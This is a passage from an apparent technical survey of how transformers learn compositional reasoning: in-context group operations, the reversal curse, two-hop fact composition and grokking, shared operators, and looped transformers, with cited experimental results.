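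Interventions on the network's attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention, show that one head in the last layer does nearly all the verbatim copying. The probability of the copied answer rose by 0.91 when this head's output from a sequence that allows copying was pasted into one that doesn't. No other head had an effect above 0.08. The same head does the commutative copying, with an effect of 0.48. It promotes the symbol it attends to more than 97% of the time, even in dihedral groups, where the mirror-image fact can give the wrong answer. The network has therefore learned commutativity partly as a rule of thumb that it applies too widely.

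Identity recognition combines two steps. One head raises the scores of both symbols in the question, and another lowers the score of the symbol that earlier facts identify as the identity. When Todd and colleagues inserted a false fact that made one of the symbols look like the identity, the network lowered that symbol's score.

For cancellation, they found a small part of the network's vectors that appears to hold the set of group members, and a second that holds the answers already ruled out. Swapping the first part between sequences changed the answer as predicted 99.8% of the time. This is somewhat weaker evidence than the copying result, because they found that first part by training it to produce the predicted answers.

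Associativity was the last skill to develop, and it was not tested causally. Among networks of different sizes that all reached at least 93% overall accuracy, associative accuracy ranged from 52% to 86%, with no clear trend.

The network learned to recognise the identity in the in-context task but apparently not in the experiments by Kvinge and colleagues, perhaps because the identity helps with a larger share of the in-context questions. It determines only 199 of the 10,000 cells in the table for addition modulo 100, but it can solve over a quarter of the in-context questions that copying cannot. Kvinge and colleagues suggest that a network is more likely to learn a property that simplifies many cases.

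Accuracy collapsed on magmas, which are operations with no required properties. As with the random table, the facts given in context do not determine an unseen product.

### Long products in few layers

Associativity matters most for long chains. Multiplying eight elements from left to right takes seven sequential steps. Because grouping doesn't change the product, a network can instead multiply neighbouring pairs in parallel, do the same with the four results, and then multiply the last two, which takes three rounds. A chain of T elements needs about log₂ T rounds.

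The same divide-and-conquer strategy works for any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that changes state as it reads symbols. Each symbol acts as a function from states to states, and composing functions is always associative, even when the order of the symbols matters. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) uses this associativity to prove that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton with a depth that grows only logarithmically with input length. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) applies the strategy to networks without attention.

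To merge steps this way, the network must represent a whole function at every merge. Addition modulo 50 has only 50 such functions, because adding 7 and then 9 is the same as adding 16. Rearrangements of five objects have 120. For functions from random tables over 50 tokens, the only general limit is the total number of possible functions, 50⁵⁰. Merging steps is therefore practical only when the algebra keeps the number of combined functions small.

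Some automata need even fewer layers. For example, a network can check whether a sequence contains an even number of 1s by counting them all at once, since their order is irrelevant, and then checking whether the total is even. An automaton is called "solvable" if, roughly, it breaks down into counting steps like this. For every solvable automaton, a fixed number of layers is enough however long the sequence is, though the network may have to be much wider. The automaton that tracks rearrangements of three objects is solvable, but the one for five objects is not. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no network of reasonable size can simulate a non-solvable automaton on sequences of every length with a fixed number of layers.

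*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes how language models can combine both shortcuts to track a series of rearrangements. They first compute the parity, which is whether the rearrangement amounts to an even or odd number of swaps. Parity depends only on a count, so a constant number of layers can compute it. They then find the rest of the state by associative merging. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal vectors, should therefore recover the parity perfectly from some fixed layer onward. Its accuracy on the full state should improve exponentially with depth, because each round of merging doubles the stretch of input that a vector summarises.

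A shortcut that works by merging must eventually fail as the chain gets longer, because a network with a fixed number of layers can complete only a fixed number of rounds. A counting shortcut may fail even sooner, on counts that never occurred in training. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* reports that ordinary training finds shortcuts under ideal supervision, but that these shortcuts fail in more demanding settings.

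### The reversal curse

Relations can have inverses as well. "Wife of" is the inverse of "husband of", so anyone who learns that Alice's husband is Bob can work out who Bob's wife is. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that language models often could not do this, a failure they called the reversal curse. Models that they fine-tuned on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey through Time'" could not name the director when given the film. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

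*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that reversing a fact correctly requires the inverse relation, and that simply exchanging A and B can produce a claim the original fact does not support. The usual summary, that a model trained on "A is B" does not learn "B is A", is therefore slightly misleading.

Chang and colleagues point out that coverage predicts the failure, because a fact stated in one direction shares no contexts with the question asked in the other. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested whether a network can instead learn from other facts that relations can be reversed. Its largest data set had 20,000 facts, built from 1,000 entities and 20 relations, and training included all but 200 of them in both directions. A transformer trained with ordinary next-token prediction stored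 the 19,800 reversed facts it was shown, but still got close to 0% on the reversals of the other 200.

Training the inverse mapping directly works better. One remedy hides words anywhere in a sentence and trains the network to fill them in using the text on both sides. Another puts a copy of the sentence with hidden words before the full sentence, so that a next-token model also has to recover what is missing. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the two:

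| Data set | Filling in hidden words | Next-token training with a masked copy | Either, if training never hides A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The first two columns don't compare the methods fairly, because the last two rows use different pretrained models, BERT-Large and Gemma 3 4B. The last column matters more. Both remedies fail completely if the network never has to predict A from B, so they work by training the network on each reversal.

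The networks' internal vectors support this interpretation. The vector for a reversed fact was no closer to the original's than expected for separate entries in memory, and a linear probe could not find a consistent step from one to the other. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that networks store the two directions as separate entries, though they do not rule out a nonlinear connection.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, reduced the reversal curse without training on reversed facts, by adding statements that seem to carry no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", to the training data. A pretrained model with a billion parameters then scored 50% on real-world reversals, compared with almost 0% without these statements.

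Ma and colleagues explain the effect with a proof for a one-layer transformer that assumes the vectors for "husband" and "wife" are exact opposites. Under this assumption, "the name of Alice" carries the same information as "the wife of Alice's husband". The network learns that both "Alice's husband" and "Bob" have the name Bob, and that the wife of "Alice's husband" is Alice. Replacing "Alice's husband" with "Bob" gives the reversed fact, that Bob's wife is Alice. Under the coverage principle, this swaps two equivalent fragments, so the remedy seems to turn a problem about inverses into one that pattern matching can solve. The knowledge that the two relations are opposites comes from the assumption, which they present as an idealisation of what pretraining provides.

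*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) conjectures that the reversal curse arises because networks fail to bind the different appearances of a concept into one representation. A network may represent Alice one way as the subject of a sentence and another way as the answer to be predicted, and it may also entangle the representations of different concepts. Designs that counter these problems overcame the reversal curse in the study's experiments, but they rely heavily on human scaffolding, such as advance knowledge of where the concepts are in a sentence.

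The binding account fits the separate entries that Coda-Forno and colleagues found, but so do other explanations. *DiffER* (2026) describes a common one, in which parts of a transformer work like a dictionary that can find a value from its key but not a key from its value.

Neither the study by Coda-Forno and colleagues nor the one by Ma and colleagues tested a frontier model, and the largest model in either had four billion parameters. They show that the reversal curse persists under ordinary next-token fine-tuning in 2026, but not how often it affects today's strongest models. Testing those models is difficult because their training data probably contain most well-known facts in both directions, so a correct reversal may be simple recall. The curse concerns knowledge stored in the weights. Language models use a fact much more flexibly when it is in the prompt, so a model that looks the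 fact up before answering can often avoid the problem.

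## Shared operators across positions and across depth

A network shares an operator when one learned computation serves several steps of a task. In a two-hop task, this is possible when f1 and f2 are the same function f:

t = f(f(x1, x2), x3)

Questions about people have this form because any fact can serve at either step. Suppose "Bob works at the harbour" appears in a network's training data only as a separate sentence. If the network has one lookup operation that it can apply anywhere, it can use this fact to answer where Alice's son works. If it has a separate lookup for each step, the sentence may not help with the second step.

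### Same weights at every position, different weights at every layer

A transformer layer applies the same weights at every position, so the steps it carries out in parallel share those weights. If an input contains the sums 2 + 5 and 3 + 4 in different places, one layer can work out both at once with the same adding operation.

Steps that depend on each other do not share an operator, because they happen in different layers and each layer has its own weights. To work out (2 + 5) + 4, the network must first compute 2 + 5, so the second addition has to happen in a later layer. The network will learn to add in that layer only if the training examples require it.

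Chain of thought avoids the problem because the written 7 passes through all the layers from the beginning, so the layers that did the first addition can also do the second.

### Facts that appear only on their own

Most later work builds on an experiment by Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They invented 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 of the relations, each leading to a random entity, which makes 40,000 atomic facts. They trained an 8-layer transformer from random weights.

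The training set contains all 40,000 facts as separate examples, plus two-hop combinations built from 38,000 (95%) of them. The main run used 273,600 combinations, about 38% of those the 38,000 facts allow. The other 2,000 facts are isolated, meaning they appear in training only on their own.

The in-distribution test uses new combinations of the 38,000 facts, and the out-of-distribution test combines two isolated facts. Unlike in the random-table experiments, the network has seen both facts it needs, so a failure can be attributed to the network.

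The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, and until then its in-distribution accuracy never exceeded 9.2%. That accuracy became nearly perfect with around 50 times as much training, but out-of-distribution accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps. Larger networks and larger sets of entities did not change this. A higher ratio of combinations to facts made grokking faster. With 18 combinations per fact, close to the maximum of about 19, in-distribution accuracy reached 96.7% before the network had finished fitting its training data.

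Pattern matching could explain the in-distribution success, so that success is not evidence of a shared operator. In the main run, two facts that lead to the same bridge entity have about 2.7 second relations in common on average, so swaps connect nearly all the test questions to the training data. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a network only on combinations, without any single facts. It still learned to handle new combinations, though it took much longer. Only the isolated facts test whether a network can learn something in one place and use it in another.

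### Two copies of each fact

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and causal tracing to work out how the network answers after grokking:

1. The layers up to layer 5 look up the first fact and store the bridge entity in the vector at the first relation's position.
2. The second relation waits at its own position until the bridge entity is ready.
3. Layers 6 to 8 combine the two and look up the second fact, which gives the answer.

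Before grokking, the logit lens already revealed the bridge entity in the layer 5 vector, but replacing that vector had little effect on the answer. The network had probably memorised each combination as a separate fact. The effect of the replacement grew strongly during grokking, as the network came to rely on the second lookup.

Wang and colleagues explain the switch from memorising to the two-step solution by how much each one stores. Memorising requires storing 40,000 facts and 273,600 combinations. The two-step solution stores 40,000 facts in the lower layers and at most 38,000 copies in the upper layers, about a quarter as much in total. Weight decay slowly favours the solution that stores less, and stronger weight decay did make grokking faster.

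The same account explains why the network scored zero on isolated facts. The lower layers contain these facts because the network has to answer single questions about them. The upper layers contain only facts that occurred as a second step in training, and isolated facts never did. When the network failed on isolated facts, the bridge entity and the second relation were both in their usual places at layer 5, so the first step had worked, but the upper layers had no copy of the second fact.

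### The first step works and the second fails

Wang and colleagues used isolated facts at both steps of each out-of-distribution question, so their accuracy figures could not show which step failed. Ye and colleagues tested the steps separately, and so did Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. The table gives the results from Zhang and colleagues, who ran 3.5 million training steps.

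| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in combinations | Seen in combinations | perfect, after grokking |
| Isolated | Seen in combinations | over 80%, much later |
| Seen in combinations | Isolated | almost zero |
| Isolated | Isolated | almost zero |

Operator sharing works in the second row. The tokens "Alice, son" are in the same positions whether they form a complete question or the start of a longer one, so the same lower layers can look up her son, Bob, in both cases. The network only has to produce the same vector for Bob whichever fact led to him.

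Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing the bridge entity's vector with one from a different fact that leads to the same entity. Early in training, the swap usually stopped the network from giving the correct answer. It began to work for facts seen in combinations as in-distribution accuracy rose, and later for isolated facts, as accuracy in the second row rose. The causal tracing by Chang and colleagues did not include this more precise test.

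The lookup does not carry over to the upper layers, even for facts that the network uses in combinations. Ye and colleagues removed every training question that used certain facts at the second step, but kept questions that used them at the first. The network consistently failed when it needed those facts at the second step. Facts that occurred more often as second steps in training became usable at that step sooner.

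When Zhang and colleagues blocked attention from the relation to the entity in layers 6 to 8, the network still answered most single-fact questions, because the lower layers had already found the answer. When they blocked attention from the second relation to the first in the same layers, accuracy on two-hop questions fell to nearly zero. Training on single facts therefore almost never requires the upper layers to look anything up, so they mostly learn to convert a finished answer into an output.

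Zhang and colleagues then trained layers 6 to 8 on the isolated facts, replacing the tokens with the layer-5 vectors that represent the entity and the relation. Accuracy rose substantially in both failing rows, although the network had still seen no combination containing an isolated fact. This is the most direct evidence that a missing copy in the upper layers causes the failure.

Putting the facts at the right depth may not be enough in a large pretrained model, though. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports an attempt to store invented first-step facts in earlier layers than second-step facts by updating only some layers at each stage of training. The model still could not combine the facts. This may be because a copy in the upper layers helps only if it accepts the bridge entity in the form the lower layers produce. Zhang and colleagues trained their copies on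 vectors of this form.

### Counting the copies from a network's size

Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, looked for the second copy without relying on the network's internal vectors. Earlier work had found that transformers can memorise about 2 bits of facts per parameter, so the amount a network of a given size can learn should show how efficiently it stores the facts.

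They invented between 1,000 and 250,000 people, each with 17 relations to other people and four properties such as an employer. They then trained transformers with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on questions such as "What was Bob's mother's boss?". The table shows the storage needed for the relations among 1,000 people, excluding names and properties. N is the number of people and R the number of relations.

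| Way of answering | Storage in bits | For 1,000 people | Answers a new question if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorise every two-hop answer | N R² log₂ N | 2.9 million | never |
| A separate lookup for each step | 2 N R log₂ N | 340,000 | training used each fact at the same step of a two-hop question |
| One lookup, used twice | N R log₂ N | 170,000 | training contained both facts anywhere |

Without chain of thought, the networks' capacity fitted two copies of the facts better than either alternative. With chain of thought, it fitted one copy. The measure is rough, since the networks stored only about 1.6 bits per parameter on single-fact questions, but this error is smaller than the factor of two between one copy and two. Johnston and colleagues do not call the result conclusive.

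The generalisation tests are consistent with the two-copy account. Networks without chain of thought handled new combinations, but failed whenever training had excluded some part of a question from the step that uses it. Networks with chain of thought always succeeded when training had excluded a fact from the second step, but never when it had excluded a person from the first, so storing facts once does not guarantee that a network can use them everywhere.

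One result conflicts with the table of four cases above. Johnston and colleagues found no success with facts missing from the first step, while Ye and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues found that networks eventually succeed with such facts. The difference may come from network size, as many of the networks had little spare capacity, but nobody has tested this.

Johnston and colleagues also trained probes to read the bridge entity from the networks' vectors. The probes did no better on networks that seemed to combine facts than on networks that memorised the answers, although the two kinds generalised differently.

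### Looking up two facts at once

Wang and colleagues' second task requires two facts that do not depend on each other. The data contain 1,000 entities with 20 attributes, such as age, and each attribute takes one of 20 values. Given an attribute and two entities, the network must classify the first entity as, for example, younger than, the same age as or older than the second. It is trained on all 20,000 facts individually, but 10% of them never occur in a training comparison.

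The network again generalised only through grokking, but this time it also learned to compare entities using the isolated facts. By layer 5, the network has looked up each entity's value at that entity's own position, and the later layers compare the two values. The second lookup does not depend on the first, and both happen in the same layers, so one copy of each fact is enough.

Wang and colleagues credit the parallel lookup for the difference between the tasks, but the comparison task is also easier because it needs the isolated facts only in the lower layers. Its upper layers compare values that training has covered thoroughly, with about 16 examples for each attribute and pair of values. In the composition task, the upper layers have to retrieve the isolated facts. The comparison result is therefore consistent with the network being able to use an isolated fact at the first step, but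 it gives no reason to expect that the network could also use one at the second.

### One addition module for numbers and variables

*Assign and Add* (2026) examines sharing between two forms of the same sum. The network reads assignments followed by a sum, such as "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19", and must output 36. Addition is modulo 59, and there are 12 variables. The network has two layers with one attention head each. Only the second layer has an MLP, the part of a layer that transforms each vector separately.

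The training data leave out about 30% of the 3,481 possible pairs of numbers, whether the numbers are written directly or as variables. If 1 + 3 is missing, so are c + 3 with c = 1 and 1 + c with c = 3. Some variables also never appear on one side of the sum. The trained network scored above 98% on sums with zero, one or two variables, and 99.4% on a set of pairs left out of training.

These scores alone do not show that the network has only one adding module. It could have one for numbers and another for variables, each of which learned to add unseen pairs. A sharper test would include 1 + 3 as numbers in training and leave out only the forms with variables. The case for a single module rests on three findings about the network's internals:

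- The vector that enters the MLP is nearly the same for 3 + 4 and for two variables that stand for 3 and 4. Vectors for different sums are much less alike.
- Probes could not read the answer before the MLP, but they could read it afterwards.
- With the rest of the network removed, the MLP received only what the second attention layer passes on from two numbers. It gave the right answer for 99.94% of all pairs, which means about two errors.

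The last finding is the causal evidence that these components are enough to add numbers. The first finding extends this conclusion to variables, because an MLP that receives nearly the same vector will give nearly the same output. The MLP adds by the rotation method described earlier for modular addition.

The network's design made this outcome likely, because it has only one MLP, in the last layer, and any variable has to become a number before it reaches that MLP. A deeper network might have built separate adders for numbers and variables at different depths. The detailed analysis also covers only one training run, although a second run showed similar jumps in accuracy at different times.

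The network learned the task in three phases:

1. In the first 5,000 steps or so, it learned to add numbers almost perfectly but could hardly use variables.
2. Around step 5,300, accuracy on sums with variables jumped. The first attention layer had learned to mark each assigned number with its variable, and the second had learned to fetch the number whose mark matches the variable in the sum.
3. Between steps 14,500 and 16,000, it learned to handle the variable b on the side of the sum where b had never appeared in training. Until then, attention had failed to fetch b's number when b was there.

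This order suggests why the network reuses its adder. The adder already works by the time the network learns about variables, so the network only has to learn to deliver the right numbers to it. A proof for a simplified model supports this by showing that, with the adder in place, the first training step on sums with one variable pushes the second attention layer towards matching variables with their marks. The network still needs enough practice, as sums with two variables had to be at least a fifth as common in training as sums of plain numbers.

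The third phase shows that a shared module is useful only if it receives its inputs. The network could add b's number to any other number long before it could find b's number on both sides of the sum.

### Sharing in the task, in the weights and in the computation

"Sharing" can refer to the task, the weights or the learned computation, and each can occur without the others. A task shares an operator when two steps require the same function. An architecture shares weights when it applies the same weights at both steps. A trained network shares a computation when it carries out both steps in the same way.

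In Wang and colleagues' composition task, both steps are lookups in the same set of facts, but they happen in different layers and the network learns them separately.

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, found a case where the task and the weights are shared but the computation is not. They trained networks, including an LSTM (a recurrent network that applies the same weights at every time step), to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, both modulo 100. They then froze the weights and searched for the smallest subset that could still compute the first sum.

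When Csordás and colleagues removed these weights, the LSTM's accuracy on a + b fell to 2%, but its accuracy on c + d stayed at 100%, so it had learned two separate adders. The result was much the same when they fed it one pair at a time, which would have let it use one adder twice. They suggest that learning to route both pairs to one adder is harder than learning addition separately for each pair, because each pair enters and leaves the network through its own units.

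In the parallel two-hop task from Chang and colleagues, the same layers process (x1, x2) and (x3, x4), but the two pairs use unrelated random tables, so the network has to compute different functions with the same weights. A network can also reuse a computation where the task does not guarantee that it applies. The copying head that Todd and colleagues found answers "jp" by copying the answer to "pj", even in groups where the two products can differ.

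| Case | Same function in the task | Same weights | Same learned computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop facts (Wang and colleagues) | yes | no | no |
| Comparing two entities (Wang and colleagues) | yes | yes | yes |
| Sums of numbers and of variables (*Assign and Add*) | yes | yes | yes |
| Two separate sums in an LSTM (Csordás and colleagues) | yes | yes | no |
| Parallel random tables (Chang and colleagues) | no | yes | no |
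| Copying mirrored products (Todd and colleagues) | not always | yes | yes |

Sharing weights lets a network reuse a computation but does not ensure that it will. For sequential steps, the obvious remedy is to share weights across depth as well as across positions. When Wang and colleagues made the last four layers of their network share weights with the first four, it began to answer questions about isolated facts, though long after it had learned to handle new combinations of the other facts.

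## Looped transformers: what sharing weights across depth achieves and where it fails

A looped transformer passes its input through the same block of layers several times. Wang and colleagues made one version of their network a looped transformer by sharing weights between its first four and last four layers, so any fact stored in those weights was available at both steps of a two-hop question. Researchers have since tested looped networks on harder versions of the task, and accuracy on isolated facts has ranged from nearly 100% to under 10%.

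### One block of layers, applied repeatedly

Let h⁽⁰⁾ be the input vectors, one for each position, and let f be the block of layers. Each loop computes

h⁽ʳ⁺¹⁾ = f(h⁽ʳ⁾)

After R loops, the network converts the vector at the last position into an answer. A block of L layers looped R times does as much computation as L × R separate layers but has only L layers of weights. Researchers also call such networks recurrent-depth transformers.

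With two loops, the question "Alice, son, workplace" would ideally go as follows:

1. At the start, the three positions hold the embeddings of "Alice", "son" and "workplace". An embedding is the vector that the network has learned for a token.
2. In the first loop, the block looks up Alice's son, and the vector at the position of "son" comes to represent Bob. The position of "workplace" keeps its relation for later.
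3. In the second loop, the same block receives a vector for Bob followed by a vector for "workplace". During training it received much the same input for the single fact "Bob, workplace", so the same lookup gives the harbour.

The third step works only if the vector for Bob that leaves the first loop is similar enough to the embedding of the token "Bob". The block must also learn to preserve finished answers in later loops, such as the answer to "Bob, workplace" that the first loop produces.

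The looped design dates from *Universal Transformers* (2018), which combined shared weights with a mechanism for deciding when to stop looping. In *The Devil is in the Detail* (2021), Csordás and colleagues considered the design well suited to tasks that repeat an operation, but noted that a model with fewer distinct weights can store less.

*Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks* (2021) reports that sharing weights across layers raised average accuracy for almost every model tested. On the string-editing task that Hupkes and colleagues designed, a network with shared weights scored 82.8% on systematicity and 63.4% on productivity, while their much larger standard transformer had scored 72% and 50%.

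### Learning to combine isolated facts

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli and colleagues repeated Wang and colleagues' two-hop experiment. They trained a four-layer block with 1, 2, 4 or 8 loops and tested it on questions that combine two isolated facts.

The network with one loop, which is an ordinary four-layer transformer, never learned to answer these questions. The two-loop network succeeded after about 7,000 epochs, and the four-loop network after about 2,000. The four-loop network also trained in fewer hours, although each pass takes twice as much computation as in the two-loop network. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does as much computation as the two-loop network, stayed at zero accuracy however long it was trained.

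It isn't obvious why four loops help with a question that has only two steps. The extra loops may let the network refine the vector for the bridge entity between the two lookups, but the experiment does not test this.

The looped networks learned in three stages. Using the logit lens, Kohli and colleagues found a different internal pattern in each:

| Stage | What the network can answer | What the logit lens finds |
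|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training questions only | The answer, without a reliable trace of the bridge entity |
| 2 | New combinations of facts seen in combinations | The bridge entity, then the answer at greater depth |
| 3 | Combinations of isolated facts | The same sequence for isolated facts |

The third stage began only when accuracy on the second kind of question was nearly perfect, long after the four-loop network had fitted its training data at roughly 100 epochs.

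The paper's causal tracing also gives a slightly different reason why ordinary transformers fail. In its eight-layer network, the bridge entity became readable around layer 5 for familiar facts but only from layer 7 for isolated ones, which left too few layers for the second lookup. Wang and colleagues found the bridge entity at layer 5 in both cases and attributed the failure to a missing copy of the second fact. Looping would help with either problem, because the second lookup can start again from the first layer.

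Zhang and colleagues trained a looped network on the same kind of data and on natural-language questions built from Wikidata5M, a collection of real-world facts. They tried two designs, one like GPT-2 and one like Meta's newer Llama models. The table shows their accuracy on the questions that ordinary transformers fail on.

| Network and data | Only the second fact isolated | Both facts isolated |
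|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, symbols | 97% | 84% |
| Llama design, symbols | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-2 design, natural language | 79% | 66% |
| Llama design, natural language | 74% | 62% |

An appendix to the same paper gives 60% instead of 84% for the first row, so these figures are approximate. All are far above the ordinary network's accuracy, which is nearly zero.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the vector for the bridge entity with the vector that the same entity has as an input token, after one layer of processing. The cosine similarity was 0.81 in the looped network and about 0 in the ordinary one. Sharing weights therefore seems to push the network towards representing an entity the same way whether it comes from the input or from an earlier lookup.

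### A bridge entity that is readable but unusable

The strongest check on the claim that sharing weights is enough comes from Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoLoop*. They generated two graphs of facts that used the same 50 relations but had no entities in common. Each graph had 500 entities and 5,000 facts. They trained a looped transformer on all 10,000 individual facts, but on two-hop questions from the first graph only, using 10,000 of the 50,000 possible.

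With two loops, the network answered 71.1% of the held-out questions about the first graph and 8.3% of the questions about the second.

The first loop worked. Fu and colleagues found that after one loop, the network gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost exactly 1 on both graphs. One loop was also enough to answer every single-fact question correctly. The network could therefore get from Alice to Bob, and from Bob to the harbour when "Bob" was in the input, but it usually could not do one after the other.

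The reason is that the block learned its lookups on clean embeddings, but the second loop has to work from a noisy version of Bob's. The vector passed to it had a cosine similarity to Bob's embedding of only 0.33 on the first graph and 0.27 on the second. The logit lens can still identify Bob with near certainty because it only compares Bob's score with those of the other tokens, and Bob can score highest even when most of the vector consists of something else.

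Fu and colleagues tested this explanation without further training. Between loops, they took the most probable token at the bridge position and mixed its embedding into the vector there. When the embedding made up 10% of the mixture, accuracy on the second graph rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. When it made up about half, accuracy on both graphs approached 100%. Because the weights did not change, the network must already have learned the second lookup, and only the format of the lookup's input had kept it from working.

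### Why the two experiments disagree

Kohli and colleagues succeeded with an ordinary looped network, while Fu and colleagues mostly failed with one, most likely because the two groups chose their isolated facts differently.

Kohli and colleagues isolated 5% of the facts in a single graph. If "Bob works at the harbour" is isolated, about 19 other facts about Bob still occur in combinations, and Bob is the bridge entity in about 137 training questions on average. Training has therefore repeatedly taught the network to produce a vector for Bob that the next loop can use. The network gets no such training on the second graph that Fu and colleagues built, where no entity is ever a bridge during training. Fu and colleagues therefore test entities that have never been a bridge, while Kohli and colleagues test unpractised facts about well-practised entities.

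The first graph also had only two training combinations per fact, compared with 7.2 in the single graph. Training lasted 3,000 epochs of 20,000 examples, while the two-loop network in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* needed 7,000 epochs of about 314,000. These differences may explain why the network did not reach full accuracy even on the first graph. Fu and colleagues say that accuracy had levelled off, but in grokking experiments accuracy can start rising again after much more training.

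They then built the intervention into the architecture and called the result DiscoLoop. After each loop except the last, the network calculates a probability for every token at each position, averages the token embeddings weighted by these probabilities, and adds the average to that position's vector. This resembles chain of thought, except that DiscoLoop works inside a single forward pass and keeps the original vector.

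DiscoLoop was nearly perfect on both graphs. On three-hop questions about the second graph, it reached roughly 65%, while the ordinary looped network stayed near zero, presumably because each extra step adds another noisy handover. When Fu and colleagues wrote the facts and questions as English sentences, DiscoLoop reached about 95% on the second graph and the ordinary looped network again failed.

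DiscoLoop was only slightly better than an ordinary looped model at general language modelling. Fu and colleagues trained 440-million-parameter versions of both on 20 billion tokens of web and mathematical text. DiscoLoop averaged 50.5 on seven standard benchmarks, and the ordinary looped model averaged 49.3.

### Facts learned after training

A network that has learned the general rule for combining facts should be able to apply it to facts it learns later. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* with a transformer that shares weights across depth. They trained it on the usual 40,000 facts until it could combine isolated ones. They then fine-tuned it on 2,000 new facts about the same entities, together with 8,000 old facts and the two-hop questions those old facts allow.

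The network could immediately use a new fact at the first step of a two-hop question. When the second step needed a new fact, the network failed, even though the logit lens still showed the correct bridge entity. Ordinary transformers show the same asymmetry with isolated facts. He et al. found that to use new facts at the second step, the network needed either another long period of training or many more examples of those facts in combinations.

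A lookup shared across loops should have made the new facts available at both steps, but it did not. The results on separate graphs suggest a reason. During fine-tuning, the network learns each new fact from its entity's clean embedding, so the new lookup may depend on details of that embedding that the vector from the first loop lacks. An intervention like the one Fu and colleagues used would test this.

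He and colleagues also question what grokking adds. The original network took about 100,000 steps to fit its training data, another 200,000 to recover the bridge entity reliably for isolated facts, and about a million in total to answer questions about those facts. In a second run, they added training questions that combined each relevant isolated fact with an ordinary one, with the isolated fact as the first step in some questions and the second step in others. The second network reached the same solution within 300,000 steps and handled new facts in the same way. They conclude that the two-step path forms early, for the familiar facts, and that the long training that follows only connects the isolated facts to it.

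In a third run, He and colleagues added only questions with an isolated fact at the second step. Accuracy rose late, as in grokking, but the logit lens did not find the bridge entity in the middle layers. They call this "fake grokking". The lens result alone is weak evidence, because the network may store the bridge entity in a form that the lens cannot read. Fine-tuning gives better evidence, because this network memorised the new facts but could not combine them with old ones at either step. A grokking curve therefore does not establish that a network has learned a reusable two-step procedure.

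### Longer chains than in training

Looping also lets us change the amount of computation after training. A network trained with 8 loops can run for 12 or 20, so it might answer questions that need more steps than any it was trained on.

Kohli and colleagues tested this on the permutation data set described earlier. They began with single facts and two-hop questions and added the next chain length only when the network got 95% of held-out questions right. The network with a varying number of loops took over 1.3 million steps to master chains of up to four hops, then needed few additional steps to reach 19 hops.

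| Loops in training | Longest chain learned in training | Longest chain handled with more loops |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 hops | 17 hops |
| 8 | 16 hops | 24 hops |

Every looped network did poorly on chains longer than those it was trained on when it ran the same number of loops as in training. Running extra loops helped only if the network had been trained with more than four. Ordinary transformers with 8, 16 and 24 layers did not extrapolate to longer chains at all.

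The networks with more loops had also trained on longer chains, so Kohli and colleagues compared networks that had all trained on chains of up to 12 hops. Those trained with six loops could handle up to 14 hops, and those trained with eight could handle up to 19.

These figures also indicate that one loop does not correspond to one step, since a network with seven loops learned 16-hop chains, more than two hops per loop. Its four layers must either contain more than one copy of the lookup, which sharing weights across loops does not prevent, or merge neighbouring relations before applying them, as in the associative shortcuts described earlier.

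Running too many loops makes the answers worse again, a failure known as overthinking. Kohli and colleagues tracked the gap between the scores of the correct answer and its closest competitor. For every chain length, the gap grew with each loop up to a peak, then shrank. Longer chains had lower peaks, so extra loops harmed their answers more.

Overthinking makes sense because a network that always trains with eight loops learns to have the right answer after the eighth but isn't trained to keep it through a ninth. Kohli and colleagues also trained a network with a random number of loops, from two to eight, for each batch of examples. This network has to keep its answer for a varying number of loops, and its gap shrank much more slowly. They could also stop the loop automatically once the prediction had almost stopped changing and its confidence was high.

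Other remedies have had mixed success. One is to feed the original input back in at every loop. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) notes that earlier studies repeatedly found this necessary but still got uneven results on harder problems, and Kohli and colleagues found that it did not fix overthinking on their task. Another remedy is to train the network to reach a state that further loops leave unchanged. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that this is the wrong goal for a task with no final state, such as simulating a grid of cells that keeps changing by a fixed rule.

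Looped transformers have shown similar limits on other tasks. In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026), a block trained with three loops on paths of four points solved paths of 16 points perfectly with six loops, but failed with fewer or more.

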